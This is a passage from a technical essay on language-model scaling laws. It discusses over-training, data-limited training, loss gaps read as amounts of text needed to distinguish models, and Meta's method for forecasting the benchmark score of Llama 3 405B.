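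If only the stronger developer over-trains, again at 100 times the optimal ratio, its effective compute advantage shrinks by a factor of 5.5. A tenfold advantage becomes 1.8-fold, and the stronger developer's loss is only 0.009 nats lower than the weaker developer's. With a threefold advantage, its loss is 0.011 nats higher. If only the weaker developer over-trains, a threefold advantage produces the same loss gap as a 17-fold advantage between optimally trained models.

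### Llama 3 8B

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its training compute was therefore about 7.2×10^23 FLOP. The re-fitted Chinchilla constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give it a parameter term of 0.173 nats and a data term of 0.032. Additional text could remove very little of this loss, since most of it comes from the model's small size. The same constants give the following comparison with compute-optimal models:

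| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2×10^23 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.205 |
| Optimal, same compute | 7.2×10^23 | 81 billion | 1.5 trillion | 0.151 |
| Optimal, a third of the compute | 2.4×10^23 | 46 billion | 0.87 trillion | 0.184 |
| Optimal, 5.5 times less compute | 1.3×10^23 | 34 billion | 0.64 trillion | 0.205 |
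| Optimal, a tenth of the compute | 7.2×10^22 | 25 billion | 0.48 trillion | 0.228 |

So a rival that used the same data and methods but split its compute optimally would reach a loss 0.021 nats lower with a third of the compute, and 0.023 nats higher with a tenth. Comparing only the FLOP figures would rank the two models wrongly in the first case.

The factor of 5.5 depends on which fitted constants are used. A separate fit to the original team's runs on web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), gives 5.3. The original Chinchilla constants, unrounded, give only 2.5, because they put the best ratio at this scale at about 60 tokens per parameter, which makes Llama 3 8B less over-trained. With those constants, the rival with a third of the compute would be slightly behind Llama 3 8B instead of ahead. The re-fit describes the original runs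 better, so about five is the more credible figure. But it is an extrapolation, because those runs used at most 341 tokens per parameter and those of Gadre and colleagues at most 640. Gadre and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Llama 3 8B was trained on each of its 15 trillion tokens only once.

Meta may recover this compute when the model is used, because the equivalent optimal model has 34 billion parameters and needs over four times as many operations per token. Meta used about 5.9×10^23 extra FLOP in training, and its smaller model saves about 5×10^10 FLOP on every token it processes. The savings exceed the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens.

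### Running out of new text

With ten times the compute, the stronger developer in the running example would want 16 trillion tokens, compared with 5.3 trillion for the weaker one. A developer without enough suitable text can train on the same text several times, with each pass called an epoch. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the classical laws treat a budget of repeated tokens the same as an equal budget of new ones.

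Muennighoff and colleagues were the first to fit a law that does. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. A few repeats did almost no harm: their largest model finished with only 0.5% higher loss after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. To describe longer training, they assumed that each repeat of a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The total then approaches a limit, which they approximated as

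D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and D′ is the amount of new text that would have been equally useful. D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The fitted constant R* was 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last.

| Epochs | Equivalent new text, as a multiple of the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
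| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

They used a similar formula for parameters, reasoning that a very large model cannot learn more from a small dataset than it contains. The constant for parameters was 5.3, lower than the one for epochs, so in this law extra parameters lose value sooner than extra epochs.

Suppose the two developers in the running example have the same 500 billion usable tokens. If we put both of these decay formulas into the re-fitted Chinchilla law and choose the best split for each developer, the weaker one has a reducible loss of 0.113 nats and the stronger one, with ten times the compute, has 0.101. The gap is 0.012 nats, down from 0.032 with unlimited text. Even infinite compute would only lower the stronger developer's reducible loss to 0.100. A milder shortage would shrink the gap much less. If both had the 5.3 trillion tokens that the weaker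 developer wants, the stronger one would need only about three epochs, and its lead would be about 0.030 nats.

### When more compute makes the model worse

In the 2023 formula, repeating data can stop helping but can never raise the loss. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, which means it learns details peculiar to that text and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen, but they expected better training settings to prevent it and left most of the affected runs out of their fit. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that loss rose after too many repeats, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

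Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm to the law explicitly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

Here repeated tokens count in full towards the data term but also carry a penalty, which is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. P measures how prone a training recipe is to overfitting. A version with four constants fits better, and its penalty grows faster than the number of repeats. Even the one-constant version fits the 2023 runs better than the 2023 formula does.

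A standard defence against overfitting is weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual setting, cut P by about 70%. They then trained the models that their law recommended for a dataset of 250 million tokens, with these results:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Perplexity, usual weight decay | Perplexity, strong weight decay |
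|---|---|---|
| 3×10^18 | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 5×10^18 | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 10^19 | 23.13 | 20.34 |

With the usual setting, doubling the compute from 5×10^18 FLOP made the model slightly worse. Over the whole range, 3.3 times the compute lowered the loss by 0.011 nats with the usual setting and by 0.120 nats with the strong one. The law may not have picked the best model at each budget, so the contrast could be somewhat exaggerated. Even so, a richer developer with limited text could lose most of its advantage through one badly chosen setting. When text was plentiful enough that models saw it only once, the strong setting raised the loss at every budget.

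Lovelace and colleagues also disagree with the 2023 advice to use extra compute mainly for more epochs. For 500 million tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP, the optimum is 950 million parameters and seven epochs under the 2023 law, but 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under theirs. They trained both models, and the larger one had a lower perplexity (17.73 against 19.34). They attribute the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants in the earlier analysis, which came from another team's runs and fitted the 2023 runs poorly. When the constants are re-fitted to the 2023 runs, the decay in the value of extra parameters almost disappears.

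In the example with 500 billion tokens, if parameters did not decay in value, the tenfold gap would be 0.027 nats instead of 0.012, because the developer with more compute would benefit from training a much larger model. The overfitting penalty would reduce the gap again, by an amount nobody has measured at that scale. So a data shortage makes extra compute less useful, but estimates of how much are very rough.

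### What better methods recover

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. Most of their experiments used only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, their best loss was 3.75 nats, and beyond a certain point, adding epochs or parameters raised the loss.

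They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings the loss fell steadily with size, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. By this formula a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 nats of the limit, so a developer who could afford one a hundred times larger would gain almost nothing. Yet the limit itself is about 1.5 nats above the loss that Kim and colleagues estimate for unlimited text. Nearly all the remaining loss is due to the shortage of data, and making the model bigger cannot remove it.

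The developer with more compute can also use it for ensembling, which means training several models separately and combining their predictions. Each model starts from different random values and is trained on the text in a different order, so the models learn somewhat different things. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach 3.17.

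They also expressed these gains as how much more text the usual recipe would need to match them. It would need 2.3 times as much to match the limit for a single well-regularised model, and 5.2 times as much to match the limit for ensembles. Both figures rest on extrapolated curves, and the second rests on curves fitted to the limits of other curves. The models they trained support smaller gains of 2.1 times for the best single model and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five. The advantage held up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest amount they tried, which is thousands of times less than a frontier developer uses.

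An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having the ensemble generate synthetic text and training a single small model on a mixture of that and the real text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They also had a model with 300 million parameters generate text for a new model of the same size, and the new model did better than its teacher. It roughly matched the 3.43 limit, although neither model was large. A developer can therefore use compute to lower loss by generating synthetic text, even without a better model to generate it.

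Regularisation also changes which text is worth using. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes a finding by Fang and colleagues (2025) that training repeatedly on carefully filtered text can beat training on a collection ten times larger that includes that text. Developers who are short of data may use compute better by filtering and repeating text than by adding poorer text.

The methods also worked in a more realistic setting, where Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the reference settings averaged 39.2%. The gains came from repeating data, using smaller batches and ensembling. Strong weight decay did not help here.

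### Different training text

Two developers with the same compute and enough text can still differ in which text they use. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained models on six datasets, ranging from general web text to computer code. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different datasets, and found that the losses of each pair followed

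L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses of the two models, each on its own kind of text, and E₀ and E₁ are the corresponding floors. The relationship held for models trained with 20 times the compute of those used to fit it.

The formula also converts one dataset's compute exponent into another's. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ) on the first dataset, it falls as C^(−κγ) on the second. The fitted values of κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. With γ = 0.178, the second exponent would be between 0.157 and 0.201, and tenfold compute would remove between 30% and 37% of the reducible loss, a fairly small difference. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72, so the choice of dataset affected the amplitude more than the exponent, much as over-training does.

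The comparison becomes harder when both models have to predict the same third text, as they would in a fair test. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a similar formula still works, though with more noise, but that the loss floor for the test text depends on the model's training data. If the models trained on different data, the floors no longer cancel, and no amount of compute will close the part of the gap that comes from the difference between them. Even with ten times the compute, a developer with unsuitable training text could stay behind permanently on that test.

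Even with identical training data, the gap depends on the subject of the test text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three datasets with between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. They divided the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a reference text and fitted the ratio as

ratio = g·C^Δ

where g is a constant and Δ is the reference text's exponent minus the other text's. A negative Δ means that the other text improves faster and the two losses converge.

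On MMLU, the losses on different subjects converged as compute increased. In models trained on one of the datasets, the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the hundredfold range of compute, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to a predicted 1.61. If both followed straight power laws, ten times the compute would cut the humanities loss by 29% and the science loss by 20%, so the richer developer's lead would look considerably larger on the humanities questions.

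As compute increased, loss improved faster on some regional varieties of English than on others. Relative to the loss on American English, each tenfold increase in compute improved the loss on Canadian English by 0.3 to 0.5%, but worsened it by 0.3 to 0.8% on Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9% on Sri Lankan English. Varieties with more speakers online tended to improve faster, probably because the training data contained more of their text. However, the scaling laws behind these figures don't include a floor, the loss that would remain however much compute was used. If one kind of text is inherently less predictable than another, its total loss will fall more slowly even when its reducible loss falls at the same rate. Some of the differences in slope may therefore come from differences in the floors.

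## The Direct Approach: loss gaps as distinguishable text

With ten times the compute, the stronger developer's model has a loss 0.032 nats per token lower than the weaker developer's. The difference on a single token is small: the stronger model gives the actual next token a probability about 3% higher, on average. Over 1,000 tokens, or roughly 850 words, the gap adds up to 32 nats, so the stronger model assigns the whole passage a probability nearly 70 trillion times higher. With three times the compute, the gap is 0.017 nats per token, and the factor for the whole passage is about 20 million.

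One way to interpret a loss, then, is by how much text it takes to notice a difference. The amount needed to tell a model's writing from a person's depends on the model's whole reducible loss, while the amount needed to tell which of two models predicts human writing better depends on the gap between their losses. The two are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike.

### Entropy plus KL divergence

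Suppose that after a certain phrase people write "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. A perfect model gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 nats. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 has a loss of 0.714. The extra 0.020 nats is its KL divergence from what people write.

In general, let p be the true probabilities of the next token and q the model's. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the loss into two parts:

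L(q) = −Σ p·ln q = −Σ p·ln p + Σ p·ln(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which is the loss a perfect model would have. KL(p‖q) is the average log-probability lost by using the model instead of the true distribution. It is zero if the model is perfect and positive otherwise. For running text, both are averages over all the text that could precede the token.

The entropy belongs to the text, so it is the same for every model tested on that text. It therefore cancels when we subtract one loss from another, a step that Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, also use:

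L(weaker) − L(stronger) = KL(p‖weaker) − KL(p‖stronger)

If a second model gives "tea" and "coffee" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, its KL divergence is 0.005 nats, which is 0.015 lower than the first model's. Tripling compute produces a gap of about that size. We can measure such a gap without knowing how predictable English is.

A single model's KL divergence from human writing is harder to obtain, because it requires knowing the entropy of that writing. If the fitted floor in the Chinchilla law equals this entropy, as Hoffmann and colleagues assumed, then the law's reducible loss is the model's KL divergence.

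### How long a model can pass as human

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used this interpretation to build a forecasting method called the Direct Approach. They wanted an upper bound on the compute needed to automate demanding work such as scientific research. Their central assumption was that indistinguishability implies competence, so if experts can't tell a model's papers from scientists' papers, the model must be at least about as good as scientists at writing them.

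The Direct Approach assumes an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time without knowing whether a person or the model wrote it. The judge starts with even odds and knows how likely each source was to produce each token. If a person would have written the next token with probability 0.03 and the model with probability 0.02, the odds in favour of a person rise by a factor of 1.5, or 0.41 nats of evidence. Other tokens favour the model. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) describes the running total of this evidence as a random walk with drift. When a person wrote the text, the average step is the model's KL divergence.

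Suppose the judge stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, which gives a 5% chance of error. The total at that point is ln 19 = 2.94 nats in the right direction 95% of the time and 2.94 nats in the wrong direction 5% of the time. The average is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65 nats. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the average length of text the judge needs:

tokens ≈ 2.65 ÷ reducible loss

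Barnett and Besiroglu call this length the model's k-performance. Their own chart uses 90% confidence, which lowers the 2.65 to 1.76.

No human judge knows these probabilities exactly. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor, which divides the evidence a person gets from each token and so multiplies the length of text needed. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the running example gives:

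| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens with a slowdown of 10 | Tokens with a slowdown of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 28 | 280 | 1,490 |
| 3×10^25 | 0.078 | 34 | 340 | 1,810 |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 42 | 420 | 2,240 |

Three times the compute lengthens the passage by 22% and ten times the compute by 51%, whatever the slowdown. Doubling the length requires halving the reducible loss, which takes about 50 times the compute rather than the 100 times in Liu's rule of thumb.

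The slowdown is mostly guesswork. The value of 53 in the table is the median from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Liu tried to estimate the slowdown from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60–70% of the time after reading, by Liu's estimate, 30 to 50 tokens, which works out to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Under the original Chinchilla law, an ideal judge would get 0.14 nats per token for a model of GPT-4's estimated compute, so the slowdown is between 5 and 14. With the corrected constants, the ideal judge would get only 0.08 nats, which lowers the range to about 3 to 8. Neither range is reliable, because the game used several different bots and the law describes loss on general text, not chat.

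Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop once they were 90% confident of its source. The researchers would then compare the volunteers with an ideal judge. Liu objects that nobody can calculate the probability that a person would write a particular sentence, and suggests asking volunteers to tell two language models apart instead, since both models' probabilities are known.

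The required length is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's staff gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, using a scientific paper as their reference point. At these lengths, small changes in the exponent greatly change the compute estimate. Liu calculates that for a model's text to pass as human over a 4,000-word paper instead of 150 words, about 27 times the length, would take about 2 billion times the compute. With the corrected exponent, it would take about 100 million times the compute.

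These figures are not forecasts of when a model could write a good paper, because a model can be competent long before it is indistinguishable from a person. For example, a model can play Go superbly in a style no human would use. Epoch AI calls the method's result a soft upper bound because there may be ways to automate reasoning that need less compute than imitating human text.

Lower loss also doesn't guarantee that a model's writing is harder to detect. Loss measures how well a model predicts human text, but a judge reading the model's output gets evidence at a different rate, KL(q‖p) instead of KL(p‖q). Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give an example in which someone models people's ages as evenly spread from zero up to some maximum. The maximum with the best likelihood is 119, the age of the oldest living person, because any lower maximum gives that person zero probability. But the resulting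 model predicts that about 17% of people are over 100, so its samples are easy to spot. They show that the goals of lowering loss and avoiding detection agree if the model is flexible enough to correct whatever the judge can detect. That is a reasonable assumption for large language models, and Liu also treats the two rates as equal when the model is close to human text.

### Which of two models predicts better

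In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson adapted the method to compare two models. Here the judge knows that the text is human and has to decide which model predicts it better. Each token adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. On average this is the loss gap, so the formula becomes

tokens ≈ [(1 − ε)·ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ε·ln(ε/(1 − ε))] ÷ loss gap

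where ε is the chance of choosing the wrong model. At ε = 0.05 the numerator is 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65 nats, as before. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the judge needs 2.65 ÷ 0.0318 = 83 tokens to detect a tenfold compute advantage and 2.65 ÷ 0.0168 = 158 tokens to detect a threefold one. That is about 70 and 130 words. Gundlach and colleagues use the original constants, which give larger gaps and therefore only 62 and 119 tokens.

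Both models' probabilities are available in this test, so an ordinary computer program can be the ideal judge and no slowdown is needed. The program also doesn't need the entropy of the text.

However, odds of 19 to 1 keep errors to 5% only if one of the two candidates produced the text. This is true when the judge is choosing between a person and a model, but not when it is comparing two models on text that a person wrote. Two equally good models can still assign different probabilities to many individual tokens, so the running total would soon drift past 2.94 nats and the judge would pick one model as better even though neither is.

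A judge who wants a true 5% error rate has to wait for the drift to outweigh this wandering. If we treat the evidence as a random walk with drift, the formula becomes

tokens ≈ 2.65 × K ÷ (loss gap)²

where K is half the variance of the evidence per token. If one of the models were the true source, K would equal the loss gap (when the gap is small) and the formula would reduce to the one above. For models that are both imperfect, K can be much larger. It is also approximately the KL divergence between the two models, which is a different quantity from the gap between their losses.

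Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated this divergence for many pairs of models from how much their relative log-probabilities varied across 10,000 texts:

| Pair of models | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same model with different random seeds (Pythia, 410 million parameters) | 0.11 on average |
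| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Two randomly chosen models | 2.2 (median) |

At 4.5 bytes per token, the loss gap from tenfold compute is only 0.010 bits per byte, about a tenth of the divergence between two models whose training runs differ only in random seed. The larger values in the table are hard to accept as literal divergences, since Kishino and colleagues put the entropy of the text itself at about 0.71 bits per byte. But these values come from the spread of the evidence, and the judge's error rate depends on that spread.

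If the two developers' models differ only as much as models trained with different seeds, K is about 0.34 nats per token. The judge then needs about 900 tokens to detect the tenfold advantage and 3,200 to detect the threefold one, instead of 83 and 158. A judge who stopped at odds of 19 to 1 would decide after about a dozen tokens and choose the worse model more than 40% of the time. The seed comparison used small models, and larger ones may agree more closely, but the developers' models also differ in size and amount of training, which should increase K. The counts of 83 and 158 are therefore best treated as optimistic low estimates. A program can quickly process even 3,200 tokens, so a developer can easily measure these gaps, although a reader would never notice them.

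### Whether the floor is the entropy

The estimates of how long a model passes as human depend on the fitted floor being the entropy of text. Liu converted the original floor of 1.69 nats per token to 0.54 bits per character and compared it with other estimates for English, most of which are near 0.8. The corrected floor converts to about 0.58, which is still low. But the comparison is weak evidence against the fits, because most of the other figures are upper bounds from guessing games and file compression, and the true entropy could be much lower.

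Better evidence that a fitted floor contains something besides entropy comes from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who found that the floor for a given test text varies with the model's training data. The text's entropy does not depend on that data, so part of the floor must come from the models. A judge who knew the true distribution would find evidence in this part too, and would need less text than the formula predicts.

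A small error in the floor has a large effect on the token count. For the weaker developer, the ideal judge needs 28 tokens, but shifting the floor by its standard error of 0.03 nats in either direction changes that to 21 or 41. If the original floor were the true entropy and the corrected formula gave the correct total loss, the judge would need only 12.

### Longer texts

Both tests assume that text is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same wherever you start reading, and Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that natural language is not. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss per character depends on how much text comes before. In ordinary web text, the loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss did seem to level off. So the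 entropy that a fitted floor should match may depend on the genre and the length of context.

In one model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, predictions from short contexts stopped improving early in training, while predictions from long contexts kept improving. If extra compute works the same way, more of the stronger developer's advantage appears late in a document. The loss gap is an average over thousands of tokens, but 83 tokens is only about 370 characters. A judge who read only the opening of a document would then need more tokens than the formula gives.

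### Rare and decisive tokens

The formulas also treat evidence as arriving at a steady rate, but a small average gap can consist of large gaps on a few tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in over a hundred training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token tends to fall within one short stretch of training, and the smooth scaling curve is the sum of many such falls at different times. This suggests that a model trained with more compute has learned some tokens that one trained with less has not, and does about as well on most of the rest.

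*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing two models that differed in the size of their initial random parameters. Most of the difference in loss came from large gains on a minority of tokens. The gains were largest on fairly difficult tokens, but not on the hardest, which were typically noise that neither model could predict.

Suppose the whole tenfold gap came from one token in every hundred. On those tokens the gap would be 3.2 nats, so the stronger model would assign the correct token about 24 times the probability that the weaker model does. A judge reading ordinary text would need to read a hundred tokens, on average, to find one of them, but a judge who could choose the text might need only one or two tokens.

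Gundlach and colleagues themselves note that their token count applies to a random sample of natural language and that specialised text would require fewer tokens. They also warn that very small differences in overall loss may correspond to large differences in ability. Their example is elementary arithmetic, which accounts for few of the tokens in a large collection of text, although a model must learn the rules to predict them. The danger is greatest in competition, where an opponent gains by finding situations the other model handles badly.

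Average loss gives such tokens little weight. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that frequent words accounted for almost 70% of total loss in the Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, compared with about 48% in the one with 160 million. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports a finding by Fang and colleagues (2024) that only 9% of tokens in natural text were "key", and that perplexity on those tokens alone correlated at about −0.96 with task performance. To judge whether a loss gap matters for a particular job, one should therefore measure it on text from that job. The gap will often be different there, because compute lowers loss faster on some subjects than on others, as Held and colleagues showed.

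### How the gap changes over time

Gundlach and colleagues developed the token count as part of an argument that small developers will catch up. In their model, a "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on training, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. The leading developer starts with the same budget and multiplies it by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from hardware that gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and from algorithms that become 2.8 times as efficient. The loss gap after t years is

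A·[(3.92^t·C₀)^(−γ) − (14.0^t·C₀)^(−γ)]

where C₀ is the starting compute, and 3.92 and 14.0 are the yearly growth factors in effective compute for the two developers. With the original Chinchilla constants, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years at 0.20 nats, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen to 0.09 nats. By the simple formula, the number of tokens needed to tell which model is better rises from 13 at the peak to 30. Gundlach and colleagues also convert the loss gap into MMLU scores, where it again rises and then falls.

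The timing of the peak depends on the compute exponent. With the much lower exponent from Kaplan and colleagues' law, the peak comes after nearly a decade. The timing also depends on the small developer getting every algorithmic improvement immediately. If it got none of them and shared only the cheaper hardware, the peak would come after nearly six years by the same equation, with a gap almost three times as large.

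Gundlach and colleagues expect the models to converge because both learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether the models would still converge if developers trained them with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, since the models could then learn skills that human text does not contain.

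## Llama 3 405B: predicting a benchmark score in two steps

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company forecast the score of Llama 3 405B, its largest model at the time, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. Meta trained the model with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, a little more than the stronger developer in the running example has with its threefold compute advantage. Meta's two-step method became the usual template for predicting benchmark scores. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-4 a year earlier, and the limits of those forecasts help explain why Meta predicted loss first and then used it to predict the score.

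### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes forecasts of GPT-4's loss and programming ability. For the loss forecast, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then extrapolated to GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate but gives no figure for its accuracy.

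The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a collection of Python programming problems. OpenAI had each model attempt each problem many times and recorded the pass rate, the proportion of attempts that worked. Averaged over problems, the logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

−mean of ln(pass rate) = a·C^(−b)

where a and b are fitted constants. This average differs from an ordinary score. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same mean logarithm as a model that solves both 30% of the time, but the first has an average score of 50% and the second 30%. So the law does not directly predict the 67.0% that GPT-4 scored on the full benchmark.

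OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

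OpenAI also reported that the trend reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it, so extrapolation would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did better than its predecessors.

The HumanEval law would also be hard to fit on a harder benchmark. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, and a harder benchmark would have few of those.

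### From compute to the loss on an answer

Meta first did small training runs with budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and models from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. At each budget, it trained models of several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done, and took the lowest point as the compute-optimal size. Extrapolating these optima to the full budget suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The parabolas became flatter as compute increased, so the exact size mattered little, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

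Meta then measured the compute-optimal models' task loss on ARC-Challenge. This loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, such as "carbon dioxide" after a question about which gas plants absorb. Meta divided the negative logarithm of this probability by the answer's length, which makes long and short answers comparable and reduces the effect of the tokenizer.

Loss on general text is easier to obtain, but it averages over all of the text. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) chose a task loss in *Densing Law of LLMs* because a test item contains a question and an answer, and only the probability of the answer matters for the score. Models also improve at different rates on different subjects, as Held and colleagues showed, so two models with the same general loss can perform differently on science questions.

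Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used task loss and general text loss to forecast the scores of OLMo 2, a family of open models, on eight benchmarks. They report that general text loss gave larger errors on five of the eight, including MMLU, but much smaller errors on ARC-Challenge. They suspect that the general text happened to resemble some of the benchmarks, and they recommend task loss as the safer choice for new subjects.

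Meta fitted a straight line to task loss against training compute, presumably with compute on a logarithmic scale, since a linear scale would not make sense over such a range. The line implies that ten times the compute lowers task loss by the same amount at every scale, whereas under the Chinchilla law the loss gap between two developers whose compute differs by a factor of ten shrinks as both use more compute. The straight line can only be an approximation, because it has no floor and would eventually predict a negative loss.

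### From the loss on an answer to a score

The next step is to fit a sigmoid that links task loss to accuracy. Small models help little here because many of them score no better than chance. Those scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and a sigmoid that rises just beyond the last data point fits them as well as one that rises much later. In an extreme example from *Hinted Scaling Laws*, a sigmoid fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%.

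Meta determined the upper part of the curve by adding its older Llama 2 models to the fit. The largest Llama 2 model used about 8×10^23 FLOP, which is about 80 times as much as the largest of the new small runs and a fiftieth as much as Llama 3 405B. Xiao and colleagues took the same approach with other developers' public models because most of their own small models scored at about chance level.

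Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and training data from Llama 3, so putting its models on the same curve assumes that two models with the same task loss get the same score, however they reached that loss. Bhagia and colleagues found a case where this assumption fails. When the prompt lists all the options and the model has to answer with a letter, small models guess. OLMo 2 7B began to improve rapidly after about 70,000 training steps, and OLMo 2 13B after about 20,000. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, both points correspond to 1.2 to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, just beyond the largest of Meta's small runs. After that, the two models followed different curves from task loss to accuracy, although they came from the same developer and used the same data mixture.

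Task loss also leaves out the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while another gives them 4% and 5%. The second model has the lower task loss, but it picks the wrong answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) concludes that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models give to incorrect choices.

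Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It predicted accuracy slightly better on average, but its values covered such a narrow range that small errors mattered more. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, the loss differed by less than 0.05 nats between guessing and a score of 83%.

### The forecast and its error

Meta extended the straight line from 10^22 to 3.8×10^25 FLOP, read off a task loss for Llama 3 405B, and converted it to an accuracy with the sigmoid. The final budget was 3,800 times the largest of the small runs, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude, which Meta describes as "over four orders of magnitude". The forecast was slightly lower than the model's actual score. Meta does not state the size of the error in its text.

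The direction of the error suggests that leaving out the floor did not hurt the prediction over this range. If the true task loss had flattened out, the line would have predicted too low a loss and so too high a score, unless an error in the sigmoid offset this.

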